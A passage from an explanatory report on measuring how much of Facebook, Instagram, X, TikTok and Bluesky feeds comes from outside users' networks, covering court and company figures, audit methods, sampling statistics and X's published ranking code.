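The 17% is lower than the quarterly report's 20.2%, perhaps partly because it covers the whole app. Reels are the most-used part of Facebook and contain nothing from friends. For example, an American who spends 100 minutes on Facebook might spend 50 in Feed, 40 watching Reels and 10 on Stories. If friends' content takes up 12 of the minutes in Feed and 5 of those on Stories, it accounts for 24% of the time in Feed but only 17% of the time on the app. These minutes are invented, but they show how the court's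 figure and Meta's could both be right.

Friends' share of the posts in Facebook's feed is under 15% in one count and 25% in another, and the quarterly report's figure of 20.2% falls between them. If the 25% includes friends' reshares, as the court suspects, reshares made up at least 10% of the feed and at least two-fifths of what came through friends. The quarterly report may include reshares too, in which case friends' share could have fallen from 25% in January 2025 to about 20% in 2026, in line with the longer decline.

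Advertisements could also explain the difference. Meta leaves them out of the quarterly report, but the court doesn't say whether the posts it counts include them. If advertisements were a fifth of everything in Feed, a category with 20.2% of the other views would have only 16.2% of the total. That is close to the court's lower figure, even if both sources treat reshares the same way. The opinion doesn't give enough detail to tell which explanation is right, or whether both are.

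The Instagram figure has a similar problem. The court compares Instagram's 5% with Facebook's "under 15%", as if both measured friends' original posts, but the document it cites for Instagram is the counterpart of the one that gave 25% for Facebook. The like-for-like comparison may therefore be 5% with 25%. Friends also account for 7% of time on Instagram, which is more than their share of posts in its feed. This is odd, because most of the time goes to Reels. The difference could come from Stories, which friends and followed accounts post, or from measuring time instead of posts.

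The sources conflict more sharply on the out-of-network share itself. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia writes that feeds once full of friends' posts "now mostly display unconnected content". In Meta's quarterly report, unconnected posts are well short of a majority unless most of the "other" category is also unconnected. Different definitions may explain the conflict. The court defines connected content as posts from accounts the user has friended or followed and doesn't mention groups, while Meta counts posts in joined groups as connected.

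Meta categorizes posts in a fixed order, which lets us estimate how much this matters. It assigns posts by friends and followed accounts to their own categories before it assigns any to "groups", so the 14.6% from groups should be posts by people the user has neither friended nor followed. Adding it to the 36.6% of unconnected posts gives 51.2%, a narrow majority. This calculation uses figures from more than a year after the court's evidence and ignores reshares, so it shows only that the two accounts can be compatible.

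Both sets of numbers come from Meta's records, but the company had different reasons to publish them. In court, Meta argued that Facebook competes with TikTok, so a small share of friends' content helped its case. In its public reports, it emphasised how much people saw from sources they had chosen. An advantage of the trial evidence is that the Federal Trade Commission could challenge it, while the quarterly report has the advantage of stated rules. The quarterly report is the better source for the out-of-network share of Facebook's feed, because the court's percentages measure friends' content.

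### Twitter and TikTok

In 2023, Twitter said that its algorithmic feed, the For You timeline, was split roughly evenly between in-network and out-of-network tweets. This figure comes closer to measuring the out-of-network share than most figures from other companies do, but it covers only one of the places where people read tweets.

In the browser data that Wang and colleagues collected in late 2023, the algorithmic timeline supplied 72% of the tweets participants saw in the two home timelines. If half of its tweets were out-of-network, as Twitter's figure suggests, those made up only 36% of the two timelines combined. Twitter's figure describes an earlier feed and can't be applied to the one X shows in 2026.

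TikTok's best-known figure comes from testimony in the Meta case. More than 70% of time on the app goes to the For You feed, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. This measures time on one screen, which is different from time spent watching strangers' videos. For You can also show videos from accounts the user follows, and people can watch strangers' videos on other screens, for example after a search.

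Zannettou and colleagues found that about a tenth of all views went to followed accounts. If a tenth of the time on For You also goes to followed accounts, and For You takes exactly 70% of the time on TikTok, then out-of-network videos on For You take 63% of the time on TikTok. If everything on the other screens came from out-of-network accounts too, the total would be 93%. The testimony is compatible with any figure from 63% to 93%, and with figures outside that range if the proportion of followed accounts has changed.

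TikTok's Friends tab has the opposite problem. It contains only videos that mutual followers have made or reshared, and people spend about 1% of their time there. Friends' videos can also appear on For You, so the 1% figure doesn't show friends' total share of viewing. In one survey that the court cites, 51% of respondents chose watching videos posted by friends as a reason for using TikTok. The survey question didn't measure time, but the result suggests that the Friends tab is a poor guide to how much people see from friends.

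### Fresh posts on Instagram

Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said on an investor call in July 2026 that over half of recommended content on Instagram Feed was less than one day old, more than double the share a year earlier. Li credited investments in faster infrastructure and in models that can identify promising new Reels as soon as someone posts them.

The figure measures only how recent the recommended content is. It is a share of recommended content, so it would be the same whether recommendations made up 10% of the feed or 90%. If Instagram replaced week-old recommended videos with an equal number of hour-old ones, the out-of-network share wouldn't change, and the new videos might cover the same subjects as the old ones.

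## Measuring feeds from outside the platform

Nobody outside a platform can check its published figures against its records, but researchers can capture what appears on people's screens and classify the posts themselves. They choose the definition of an out-of-network post and can apply the same one to several platforms. However, they observe far fewer people than the platform does, and usually only part of what those people see.

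### From a screen to a percentage

A team that wants the out-of-network share of a feed has to do six things:

1. Recruit users, or create accounts that imitate users.
2. Save the list of accounts, pages and groups that each one follows, with the date of each follow if the platform gives it.
3. Capture the feed, recording each post's author, position and time, the screen it appeared on, and the name of anyone who reshared it.
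4. Look up each author in the follow list as it stood when the post appeared.
5. Sort the posts by authors who aren't on the list into reshares by followed accounts, posts in joined groups, advertisements and recommendations.
6. Calculate a share for each user, average the shares, and work out the margin of error from the differences between users.

In *A Social Science Audit for Facebook's News Feed?*, Matias (2014) reports a talk by Christian Sandvig, a communication scholar, on five ways to audit an algorithm: get the code, survey users, scrape the site, create fake accounts, or recruit volunteers whose software collects the data. Lawyers had advised Sandvig's team against scraping. Fake accounts carried the same risk of prosecution under American computer fraud law and also put false data into the site. Sandvig preferred volunteers. In 2013 his team brought 40 people into a laboratory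 and showed them everything their friends had posted on Facebook next to what had appeared in their feeds. Of these participants, 62.5% had not known or were not sure that an algorithm chose what they saw. The participants signed consent forms, but the software also read their friends' data.

Four methods are now in use:

| Method | What it records | What it misses | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Posts that load or appear in a volunteer's browser | Phone apps, and everything after a volunteer uninstalls it | The volunteer agrees, but friends whose private posts appear do not |
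| Donated data | The history a platform keeps on a user, including phone use | Whatever the platform leaves out, and details of deleted or private posts | The donor agrees and can withhold parts |
| Sock puppet | The feed of an account the researchers control | The effect of a real person's behaviour | No user is involved, but the platform may forbid it |
| Open-protocol records | Public follows, likes, reposts and replies | Posts that people saw and ignored | The records are public, and researchers seldom ask each user |

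### Browser extensions

A browser extension is a small program that volunteers can install to record the pages their browser loads. Wang and colleagues recruited American X users in November and December 2023 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Their extension recorded each tweet that scrolled into view, along with its links and whether the participant liked it, commented on it or retweeted it. It left X unchanged for the first week, then spent the next two restricting participants to one home timeline and then the other as part of an experiment. Participants could inspect their data on a website and remove anything they didn't want to share.

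Of the 822 people who signed up, 243 supplied enough data for the analysis, and 218 completed all three weeks. The final sample was 68% male, 62.5% leaned Democratic, and 85% had some college education. Together they saw 846,494 tweets. In the first week, 43% of them saw tweets from both home timelines, so a study that captured only one would have missed some of the tweets they saw.

Wang and colleagues did not report what share of posts came from outside participants' networks. Calculating it would have required each participant's follow list. The study also covers only desktop use. Participants had to use Chrome as their main browser and open Twitter in it at least a few times a week, and the extension recorded nothing they saw on their phones. Someone who reads news on a computer and watches clips on a phone would look like a news reader in the data.

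Some extensions record what the platform sends to the browser, whether or not anyone looks at it. *Whose Values?* (2025) used one in May 2024 to download posts from both home timelines of 281 American X users. It collected an average of 207 posts per user from the algorithmic timeline and 776 from the chronological one, so about 21% came from the algorithmic timeline. Among Wang and colleagues' participants, that timeline supplied 72% of the home-timeline tweets that people saw. The 21% reflects how the software fetched posts, so researchers can use data of this kind to study the make-up of each timeline, but not to measure how much of a person's reading comes from each.

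*Whose Values?* excluded private posts (4.0%), deleted posts (1.3%) and replies that had lost their context (5.0%) from its analysis. Removing private posts protects people who never agreed to take part, but it also raises the measured share of out-of-network posts. Only approved followers can see a private account's posts on X, so these posts are nearly always in-network. If a feed of 100 posts has 40 from outside the network and 4 private ones from inside it, removing the private ones raises the out-of-network share from 40% to 41.7%.

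Volunteers also drop out of these studies. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit, 17,095 people installed an extension between July and September 2024. Only 9,386 kept it for a week, and 5,294 still had it the following January. The study had already excluded people who did less than 30% of their social media use on a desktop. People who keep monitoring software installed for months may use social media differently from people who don't.

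Extensions are fragile, too. If a platform changes the elements in its page code that an ordinary extension relies on, the extension can stop recognising posts until someone repairs it. The tool in *Social-Annotate* (2026) also attaches to particular elements in each platform's page code, but is described in the paper's subtitle as "self-healing". Phone apps need other software, such as the screen-data collector in *Crepe* (2024).

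### Donated data

European data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds on them, which they can then give to researchers. TikTok's data includes what people watched on their phones. Zannettou and colleagues paid donors between $5 and $20, depending on how much data they shared. TikTok's files also included the date on which a user followed each account.

The files identified each video only by its web address, so the researchers had to look up who had made it. They succeeded for 83.4% of nearly five million videos. People or TikTok had deleted the rest, or the accounts had become private. Without knowing who made a video, the researchers couldn't check whether the viewer followed that account, so the missing videos could affect the finding that 10.3% of views went to followed accounts. If 10.3% is a share of all views, including unmatched ones, the share among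 matched views would be about 12.4%. If every missing video also came from a followed account, the true figure would be about 27%. That extreme is unlikely, but accounts that go private may well belong to ordinary people whose friends follow them.

The researchers aimed their advertisements at Americans, but 52% of the donors who completed the survey were in Africa, perhaps because the payment was worth more there, and 91% were 34 or younger. The researchers also received 31 duplicate or near-duplicate donations from people hoping to be paid twice. About 2% of donors withheld their follow lists, and treating them as following nobody would count everything they watched as out-of-network.

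Platforms can change what they include in their files without notice. Zannettou and colleagues had viewing records going back to July 2020, about 19 months before they finished collecting. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) reports that TikTok now provides only the last 180 days, so researchers can't study the first weeks of an older account. But the donors in *SILC* (2026), who shared their files between November 2023 and September 2024, had histories of 170 to 450 days. Researchers therefore need to check the dates in every file. Lists of likes and shares are even less reliable. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) notes that they are incomplete, and in Zannettou and colleagues' data, two months of likes were missing for every donor.

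### Sock puppets

Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021), in *More Accounts, Fewer Links*, ran eight sock puppets on Twitter in April and May 2020. To choose users for the puppets to imitate, they drew 10,000 accounts at random from the 20 million that followed members of the US Congress, and kept the 9,020 that were public. They scored each account's politics by the members of Congress it followed. A clustering algorithm then grouped accounts with similar follow lists and found four communities on the left and four on the right. They picked the user in each community whose follow list overlapped most with the others' and created a puppet that followed the same accounts.

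On average, the puppets followed 96% of the intended accounts. Some private accounts didn't accept their follow requests, and several public ones blocked them.

A program saved the first fifty tweets in each puppet's algorithmic and chronological timelines at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. each day for a month. The researchers also gathered every tweet from the accounts the puppets followed, using Twitter's interface for outside software. They counted a tweet in the algorithmic timeline as out-of-network if it was missing from that collection. By this rule, out-of-network tweets averaged 55% of the algorithmic timeline, ranging from 47% to 65% across the eight puppets.

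If the collection missed a tweet from a followed account, that tweet would have counted as out-of-network, so gaps could only have raised the figure. There were probably few gaps, because Bandy and Diakopoulos found the collection essentially indistinguishable from the chronological timeline. A greater limitation is that the puppets never clicked, liked or replied, so Twitter had little information about them beyond whom they followed. The 55% therefore describes new, passive accounts with political interests, on a version of Twitter that no longer exists. The figure is compatible with the company's statement three years later that about half of its algorithmic feed was out-of-network. Later puppet studies, such as *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, have looked mainly at the political slant of recommended posts.

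Puppet accounts can miss some of the data they are set up to collect. The six Facebook accounts that Hargreaves and colleagues ran in early 2018 were supposed to record their feeds 13 times a day for 56 days, or 728 times each. But computers crashed, and Facebook or the browser sometimes showed a pop-up that only a person could answer, so each account made only between 504 and 674 recordings. The researchers averaged across recordings so that accounts with more recordings wouldn't count for more, but averaging can't recover what was in the feeds during the gaps.

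### Strangers in a chronological feed

A chronological feed of followed accounts contains no recommendations, so it is a useful test of a classification method that counts them. If the method finds any there, it is wrong. The February 2023 Twitter data that Efstratiou and colleagues analysed, from before the platform became X, would fail this test because it lists retweets under their original authors' names.

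The same problem affects the algorithmic feed, where the correct answer is unknown. The researchers counted about 3,900 accounts there that participants didn't follow and 3,400 that they did, so 53% were out-of-network. Some of the 3,900 must have arrived through retweets. In the chronological feed, retweets brought in about 0.65 unfollowed accounts for each followed one. At that rate, retweets by the 3,400 followed accounts would have brought in about 2,200 of the unfollowed accounts, leaving 1,700 that were recommended. Recommended accounts would then make up 23% of the total, less than half the uncorrected figure.

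The 23% is a rough estimate. If the algorithm showed fewer retweets than the chronological feed did, the share would be closer to 53%. Both figures are shares of accounts, not of tweets, and the counts behind them cover only some of the accounts in the data, since a subset of 376 participants saw 22,900 accounts in their chronological feeds alone. These limits don't undermine the study's main subject, how visible different kinds of account were. But a researcher who needs the out-of-network share has to record who retweeted each post at the time of capture, because that information may be impossible to recover later.

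### What Bluesky's public records show

Bluesky is built on an open protocol, which means that anyone can read its users' follows, likes, reposts, replies and quotes from public repositories. Its default feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and users can add other feeds if they want them. In October 2026, Failla and colleagues published a study of 173 million interactions by 1.1 million users between February and September 2023. They sorted every interaction by how the author was connected to the user at that moment, using the first category that fitted:

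| Connection | Interactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The user already followed the author | 107.8 million | 62.3% |
| An account the user followed had reposted or quoted the post | 21.2 million | 12.2% |
| The user followed someone who followed the author | 31.7 million | 18.3% |
| None of these | 12.5 million | 7.2% |

The first two rows add up to 74.5%, the share of interactions with posts that could have reached the user through a followed account. The user may have found some of these posts another way, such as by searching. The first row is also somewhat too large because it includes people's interactions with their own posts, such as replies that continue a thread. Failla and colleagues call the last two rows, 25.5% of the total, "exploratory".

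All of these are shares of engagement, not exposure. Public records show which posts someone liked or answered, but not which posts they read without reacting. If users reacted to posts from followed accounts 1.5 times as often per view as to posts from strangers, exploratory posts would make up 34% of views, compared with 25.5% of engagement. That 1.5 is roughly the ratio for likes among Zannettou and colleagues' TikTok users after 120 days. If the ratio were 2, exploratory posts would make up 41% of views. Nobody knows the ratio for Bluesky in 2023, so the study can't be compared directly with Meta's shares of views or with the puppets' 55%.

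#### Comparison with a random network

A further sum combines the first and third rows. It shows that at least 80.6% of interactions were with authors within two steps of the user in the follow graph. Some of that closeness could be chance, since a very popular author is within two steps of almost everybody. To estimate how much, Failla and colleagues used a null model, which is a version of the network with the pattern of interest removed. Let $k_{\text{out}}(u)$ be the number of accounts that user $u$ follows, $k_{\text{in}}(a)$ the number of followers that author $a$ has, and $M$ the total number of follows. The model links $u$ to $a$ with probability

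$$P(u \to a) = \frac{k_{\text{out}}(u)\,k_{\text{in}}(a)}{M}$$

Everyone keeps about the same number of follows and followers, but whom they follow is random. A two-step path through some other account $m$ needs a link from $u$ to $m$ and another from $m$ to $a$. Multiplying the two probabilities and adding up over every possible $m$ gives the expected number of such paths:

$$\frac{k_{\text{out}}(u)\,k_{\text{in}}(a)}{M^2}\sum_m k_{\text{in}}(m)\,k_{\text{out}}(m)$$

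In this random network, only 22.4% of the interactions would have been with authors within two steps. The gap was similar in the early, middle and late parts of the period.

Much of this gap is unsurprising, because most of the 80.6% comes from interactions with accounts the user already followed, whose posts make up the default feed. Shuffling the follows removes nearly all of these links. A more demanding test would look only at the exploratory interactions, 72% of which were with authors two steps away, and compare that share with the share expected by chance. The study doesn't report the share expected by chance.

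#### Differences between users and over time

Exploration was uneven. Among 246,000 users with at least ten exploratory interactions, a group of 22.7% accounted for 74.4% of all exploration. They reached 294 authors each on average and rarely returned to the same one. Another 18.8% directed two-thirds of their activity at exploratory posts but reached only about 32 authors, so users can have a high out-of-network share while interacting with few authors outside their network.

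The researchers also followed users through their first eight weeks. Overall, the exploratory share fell from 24.3% to 21.0%, but a clustering algorithm sorted the users into three groups of similar size:

| Group | Share of users | Exploratory share of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 34.6% | from 38.1% to 20.7% |
| Rising | 35.0% | from 16.3% to 25.0% |
| Rising, then falling | 30.4% | peak of 26.7% in week 2, ending at 16.9% |

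The three groups may not be three types of person. Users needed only 20 interactions in eight weeks to be included, or 2.5 a week, and a rate based on so few interactions can vary a lot by chance. An algorithm that groups users by the shape of their trajectories will separate chance rises from chance falls. The standard measure of how cleanly users separate into groups didn't favour three groups over other numbers, and Failla and colleagues chose three partly because two clustering methods agreed more closely on three groups than on two. The overall decline could also have happened without users changing whose posts they like, because once a user follows a stranger, likes of that person's posts count as in-network instead of exploratory.

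#### From contact to follow

Users seldom followed the strangers they reached. Of 22.3 million pairs of a user and a newly reached author, 8.4% led to a follow within 30 days, and more than 90% of those follows came in the first week. The 30-day follow rate was 11.9% for authors two steps away and 3.3% for those further away.

The odds of a follow were 0.351 times as high for distant authors as for those two steps away, after adjusting for the type of first interaction and seven characteristics of the user, such as how many accounts they followed. At that ratio, an 11.9% chance of a follow would fall to about 4.5%. Adjusting for the author's popularity widened the gap slightly, and the gap was similar across 15 overlapping subsets of users. However, the data are observational, and people two steps away may be old colleagues or members of the same hobby community whom the user would have eventually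 followed anyway.

By January 2026, Bluesky users had created more than 88,000 custom feeds with about 1.3 million subscribers in total, according to *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026). Each feed selects posts by its own rules, so the share of engagement with followed authors may have changed since 2023.

Custom feeds also allow a more direct measure of exposure. When a user opens one, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed's operator, whose software returns a ranked list of posts. An operator who keeps these lists knows which posts the feed offered each user and can compare them with the accounts the user publicly follows. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a custom feed of academic papers, shows new users a notice about its research on their first five visits. The analysis includes only users who complete those visits and don't opt out. This method works well for a single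 feed, but it can't show what the same people see elsewhere on Bluesky.

### How many users are enough

Posts from the same person's feed resemble one another, so a second hundred posts from one user say less about users in general than a hundred from someone new. For $n$ users with $m$ posts each, the number of independent posts that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

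where $\rho$ is the within-user correlation. It is 0 if posts from one user's feed are no more alike than posts from different users' feeds, and 1 if every feed is either entirely in-network or entirely out-of-network. When the overall share is 50%, a correlation of 0.2 means that users' own shares have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

Take 200 users with 100 posts each. The 20,000 posts carry the information of

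$$\frac{20{,}000}{1 + 99 \times 0.2} = \frac{20{,}000}{20.8} \approx 960$$

independent posts. At a share of 50%, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/960}$, or about 3.2 points. Treating all 20,000 posts as independent would give 0.7 points, which is far too confident.

| Users | Posts per user | Total posts | Equivalent independent posts | Margin at a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | about 960 | 3.2 points |
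| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | about 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | about 1,920 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | about 4,170 | 1.5 points |

Collecting ten times as many posts from the same 200 people barely improves the estimate. The equivalent number can't exceed $n/\rho$, which is 1,000 here, however large $m$ becomes. The 100 TikTok donors in *SILC* had a median of 46,600 different videos each. With the same correlation, their millions of videos would be worth at most 500 independent ones for estimating an average share, which gives a margin of error of about 4.4 points.

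Bandy and Diakopoulos had an even smaller sample of eight puppets. They didn't publish a margin of error for their 55%, but the range from 47% to 65% suggests a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, which would give a margin of about 5 points. This calculation assumes a random sample, but the researchers chose each puppet to be typical of its community.

In practice, the correlation is unknown and users differ in how many posts they see. A simple solution is to resample users. From 200 participants, researchers draw 200 at random, allowing repeats, keep all of each person's posts, and recalculate the share. They repeat this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Resampling individual posts instead would again treat each person's posts as independent.

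### Common failures and their signs

Many errors leave a recognisable mark in the data, so a team can find them before it publishes.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The data credit reshares to the original author | Strangers appear in a chronological feed of followed accounts |
| A redesign of the site breaks the extension | Captures drop for every participant on the same day, or one type of post disappears |
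| A puppet gets logged out or stuck at a pop-up | One account has fewer captures than the schedule calls for |
| The extension records posts that load but that nobody sees | Visits produce the same few totals, matching the batches that the platform sends |
| Deleted and private posts have no known author | The proportion of unmatched posts rises with their age |
| Someone donates the same history twice | Two files share most of their timestamps |
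| A few heavy users dominate the total | The pooled share differs from the average of users' shares |
| The analysis treats posts as independent | A study of a few hundred people reports a margin well under one point |

An outdated follow list is harder to spot because the error it causes can look like a real change in the feed. Suppose a team saves the list only at the start of a two-month study. Accounts that participants follow later will count as out-of-network, so the out-of-network share will seem to rise. If the team saves the list only at the end, those accounts will count as in-network even before participants followed them. This makes the early share too low, so the share will again seem to rise. Saving both lists and calculating the share with each shows how large the error could be.

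Other failures don't show up in the data. An extension's records look complete even if the participant does most of their scrolling on a phone, and people who uninstalled it in the first week are missing from the later weeks. A team can ask participants how much they use their phones, and compare data from the first few days for those who left and those who stayed. If those who left had a much higher or lower out-of-network share, the result for those who stayed won't apply to everyone who signed up.

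## How the recommendation system sets the share

Researchers outside a platform can measure how much of a feed comes from outside a user's network, but these measurements don't explain why. The share depends on the recommendation system, which first gathers posts it could show (candidate retrieval) and then scores and orders them (ranking). X is the easiest platform to study because it has published code for both stages. It released a rewritten version of its For You system on GitHub on 20 January 2026 and large updates on 15 May and 13 August.

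### One request through X's code

When a user opens For You, the software loads the list of accounts they follow and their recent likes, replies and shares. It then gathers candidate posts from two sources, which X (2026) calls Thunder and Phoenix in the documentation for the May release.

Thunder stores recent posts and returns those from accounts the user follows. In the January code, it covered the last 48 hours, according to *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* in the newsletter codepointer.

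Phoenix searches posts from the whole platform with a two-tower model. One "tower" is a neural network that turns the user's history into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The other turns every post into a vector of the same length. The system compares a user $u$ with a post $v$ by their dot product, multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results:

$$u \cdot v = u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_nv_n$$

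Suppose a woodworker has the vector (0.8, 0.6). A video on dovetail joints at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96, and a post about an election at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.28. Phoenix returns the highest-scoring posts, so the dovetail video becomes a candidate and the election post probably doesn't. Real vectors are much longer, with 256 numbers in the small model that X released in May. Because the user's vector comes from their past behaviour, this search favours posts from strangers that resemble what the user already likes.

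Phoenix sometimes returns posts from followed accounts too. The code therefore labels a post in-network if the user follows its author, whichever source supplied it. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

Next, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, predicts how the user will react to each remaining post. X adapted this one from Grok-1, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Unlike a chatbot, it looks up learned vectors for the post and its author and compares them with the user's history. It scores each post separately, so it can't keep posts from strangers at a fixed share of the feed.

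The May version predicts 22 signals, according to the developer nisalrenuja (2026), in *X For You Feed Algorithm*. They include likes, replies, reposts, blocks, reports and time spent on the post. A weighted sum turns them into one score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a\, p_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the predicted probability of action $a$, and $w_a$ is its weight. In an invented example, the weights are 1 for a like, 5 for a reply and −50 for a block. A friend's post with a 40% chance of a like, a 10% chance of a reply and no chance of a block scores 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90. A stranger's post with chances of 55%, 9% and 0.1% scores 0.55 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.95, so it ranks higher.

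One of the actions the system predicts is following the post's author. Users can only do this with accounts they don't already follow, so a positive weight on it raises the scores only of posts from outside their network.

Two adjustments come after the weighted sum. The first lowers the scores of repeated authors. Mintlify's *Scoring and ranking*, a guide to the code, gives the multiplier as

$$(1 - f)\,d^{\,k} + f$$

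where $k$ is the number of higher-scoring posts by the same author, $d$ controls how quickly the multiplier falls, and $f$ is its minimum. With $d = 0.6$ and $f = 0.2$, an author's second post keeps 68% of its score and the third keeps 49%. The second adjustment multiplies the score of every out-of-network post by a single factor. A factor below 1 makes it harder for strangers' posts to reach the top.

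A stranger's post can probably avoid this reduction if an account the user follows reposts it, because the repost can enter through Thunder as an in-network candidate. The January code that Mintlify quotes predicts the user's reaction to the original post and its author, so the stranger's post could be ranked by that prediction without the out-of-network reduction.

Finally, the system picks the highest-scoring posts and checks them for spam, violence and other problems. According to codepointer, the January code checked out-of-network posts under stricter rules. If the system had picked three in-network and three out-of-network posts, and the stricter rules removed one out-of-network post, the out-of-network share would fall from 50% to 40%.

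### Which settings are public

The January code listed 19 weights without their values, and in May X still kept the values out of the published files. X added the working weights on 13 August, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). The August code also covers the system that filters problematic posts, according to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*.

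The out-of-network factor affects the share more than most of these weights do. Neither the January nor the May release included the factor's production value, and codepointer's 0.7 is only an illustration.

Twitter first published an older version of the code in 2023, and X last updated it in September 2025. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines this version instead of the 2026 code because X's help pages still refer to it. In the older version, an out-of-network post has its score multiplied by 0.75 by default. Replies get another factor of 0.75, so a reply from outside the user's network keeps 56% of its score. All 30 ranking weights default to zero. X can override any of these defaults, and the release doesn't include the values it actually used.

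The older files also show that the rules for which strangers can appear have changed. In 2023, a stranger's post was normally eligible only if someone in the viewer's network had liked it or followed its author. The 2025 files still contain this filter, but Bekavac and Mayer found that the main pipeline no longer runs it. Out-of-network posts may now have no connection to the user's contacts, so two feeds with the same out-of-network share could differ a good deal in how many of those posts have one.

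Any published setting needs a date because platforms often adjust their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed after the 2023 release. Musk promised new releases every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), but the May update came sixteen weeks after the first release. In July he pledged to publish X's codebase, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, pointed out that his earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Even a complete and current set of weights wouldn't be enough to calculate the share, which also depends on each user's history and on the posts available at that moment.

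### How one setting moves the share

Suppose a feed has six slots and twelve candidates with these scores:

- in-network: 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40
- out-of-network: 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45

Without any adjustment, the six highest-scoring posts have scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. Three of them (0.95, 0.85 and 0.75) come from strangers, so half the feed is out-of-network. Multiplying the out-of-network scores by 0.7 lowers these three to 0.665, 0.595 and 0.525. The top six scores are then 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.665, 0.60 and 0.595, and only two of those posts come from strangers.

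| Factor on out-of-network scores | Strangers' posts in the six slots | Out-of-network share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% |

The share changes in steps, so a factor of 0.85 would still leave it at 50%, although some strangers' posts would appear lower in the feed. Their position matters for people who don't scroll far. In the first three slots, a factor of 0.7 cuts the share of strangers' posts from two-thirds to zero.

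The effect of a 0.7 factor depends on how the scores are spread out, so it doesn't simply cut the number of posts from strangers by 30%. The January code added a constant to the scores before applying the factor, so that heavy penalties couldn't leave a post with a negative score. If the constant were 1, the highest-scoring post from a stranger would drop from 1.95 to 1.365. The lowest-scoring in-network post would have 1.40, so all six slots would go to followed accounts.

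The rule on repeated authors can instead raise the out-of-network share. Suppose one prolific account wrote the three best in-network posts. With the multipliers of 68% and 49%, their scores become 0.90, 0.54 and 0.34. Strangers then take three of the six slots even with the factor of 0.7, and the share returns to 50%. X introduced this rule to stop one author from filling the feed, but it would also show more posts from strangers to a user who follows a few very active accounts.

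The number of candidate posts also affects the share, because strangers write far more posts than the accounts any one person follows. If there were ten strangers' posts at each of the scores above instead of one, strangers would take all six slots without a factor and three with a factor of 0.7. A shortage of friends' posts also raises strangers' share, because changing the factor doesn't add posts by friends.

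### Three feed designs

A chronological feed of followed accounts doesn't retrieve strangers' posts or score posts, so its out-of-network share is zero unless researchers credit reshares to their original authors. The share can then take any value, depending on what the followed accounts reshare. For example, if 30 of 100 posts are reshares, and 24 of those were written by people the user doesn't follow, the share is 24%. The followed accounts chose those 24 posts, so the posts reflect those accounts' tastes more than a prediction about the user.

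A platform can set the out-of-network share of a mixed feed anywhere from 0% to 100%, in two ways. It can reserve slots, for example by putting a recommendation in every second position, which gives all users a share of 50% whatever the quality of the posts. Or it can rank all candidate posts together by score, as X does in the 2026 code. The share then differs between users and from one visit to the next. Either method could produce an average like Twitter's roughly even split in 2023, but with the second, individual users could be far from that average.

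In a feed such as TikTok's For You page, following a creator is one of many signals used to choose posts. The share of posts from outside the user's network is 100% for someone who follows nobody, and it can stay high for people who follow hundreds of accounts, as it did among Zannettou and colleagues' participants. Following an account can also increase the number of strangers' posts on a subject. If a user follows a carpenter, the system may use the follow as a signal of interest in carpentry and recommend other carpenters.

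| Design | Possible share, crediting reshares to the sharer | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed of followed accounts | 0% | Nothing |
| Mixed feed | 0–100% | Reserved slots, or the scores and adjustments |
| Following as one signal | 0–100%, usually high | Predicted interest and the supply of strangers' posts |

### What likes and follows changed in 2024

Published code doesn't show how much a single like or follow changes a feed. *Uncovering the Interaction Equation* (Habib, Stoldt and colleagues, 2024) tested this on YouTube, Reddit and X between 25 May and 2 June 2024. Newly created sock puppet accounts first liked cooking posts to give the platforms some initial data. Each puppet then repeated one type of action five times, 20 minutes apart, on each of three topics: the Kansas City Chiefs American football team, elections and fitness. Control accounts did nothing after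 the cooking posts. The researchers recorded the accounts' home feeds and compared the changes.

The table gives average effects in percentage points. An asterisk marks effects that could easily be due to chance.

| Action | Posts on the topic | Posts from sources the puppet had interacted with |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: open a video | +17.5 | −1.5* |
| YouTube: like a video | +21.3 | +4.0 |
| YouTube: subscribe to a creator | +4.3 | +3.9 |
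| X: like a post | +2.7* | +2.1 |
| X: follow an account | +2.6 | +2.8 |
| Reddit: open a post | +4.2 | 0 |
| Reddit: upvote a post | +3.3 | 0 |
| Reddit: join a community | +21.7 | +24.0 |

In the last column, Habib and colleagues count a post as "in-network" if the puppet had interacted with its source in any way. A creator whose video the puppet had only liked would be out-of-network under the definition based on follows, so only the rows for subscribing, following and joining bear on the out-of-network share. Joining communities on Reddit lowered that share by about 24 points, while following accounts on X and subscribing on YouTube lowered it by 3 or 4.

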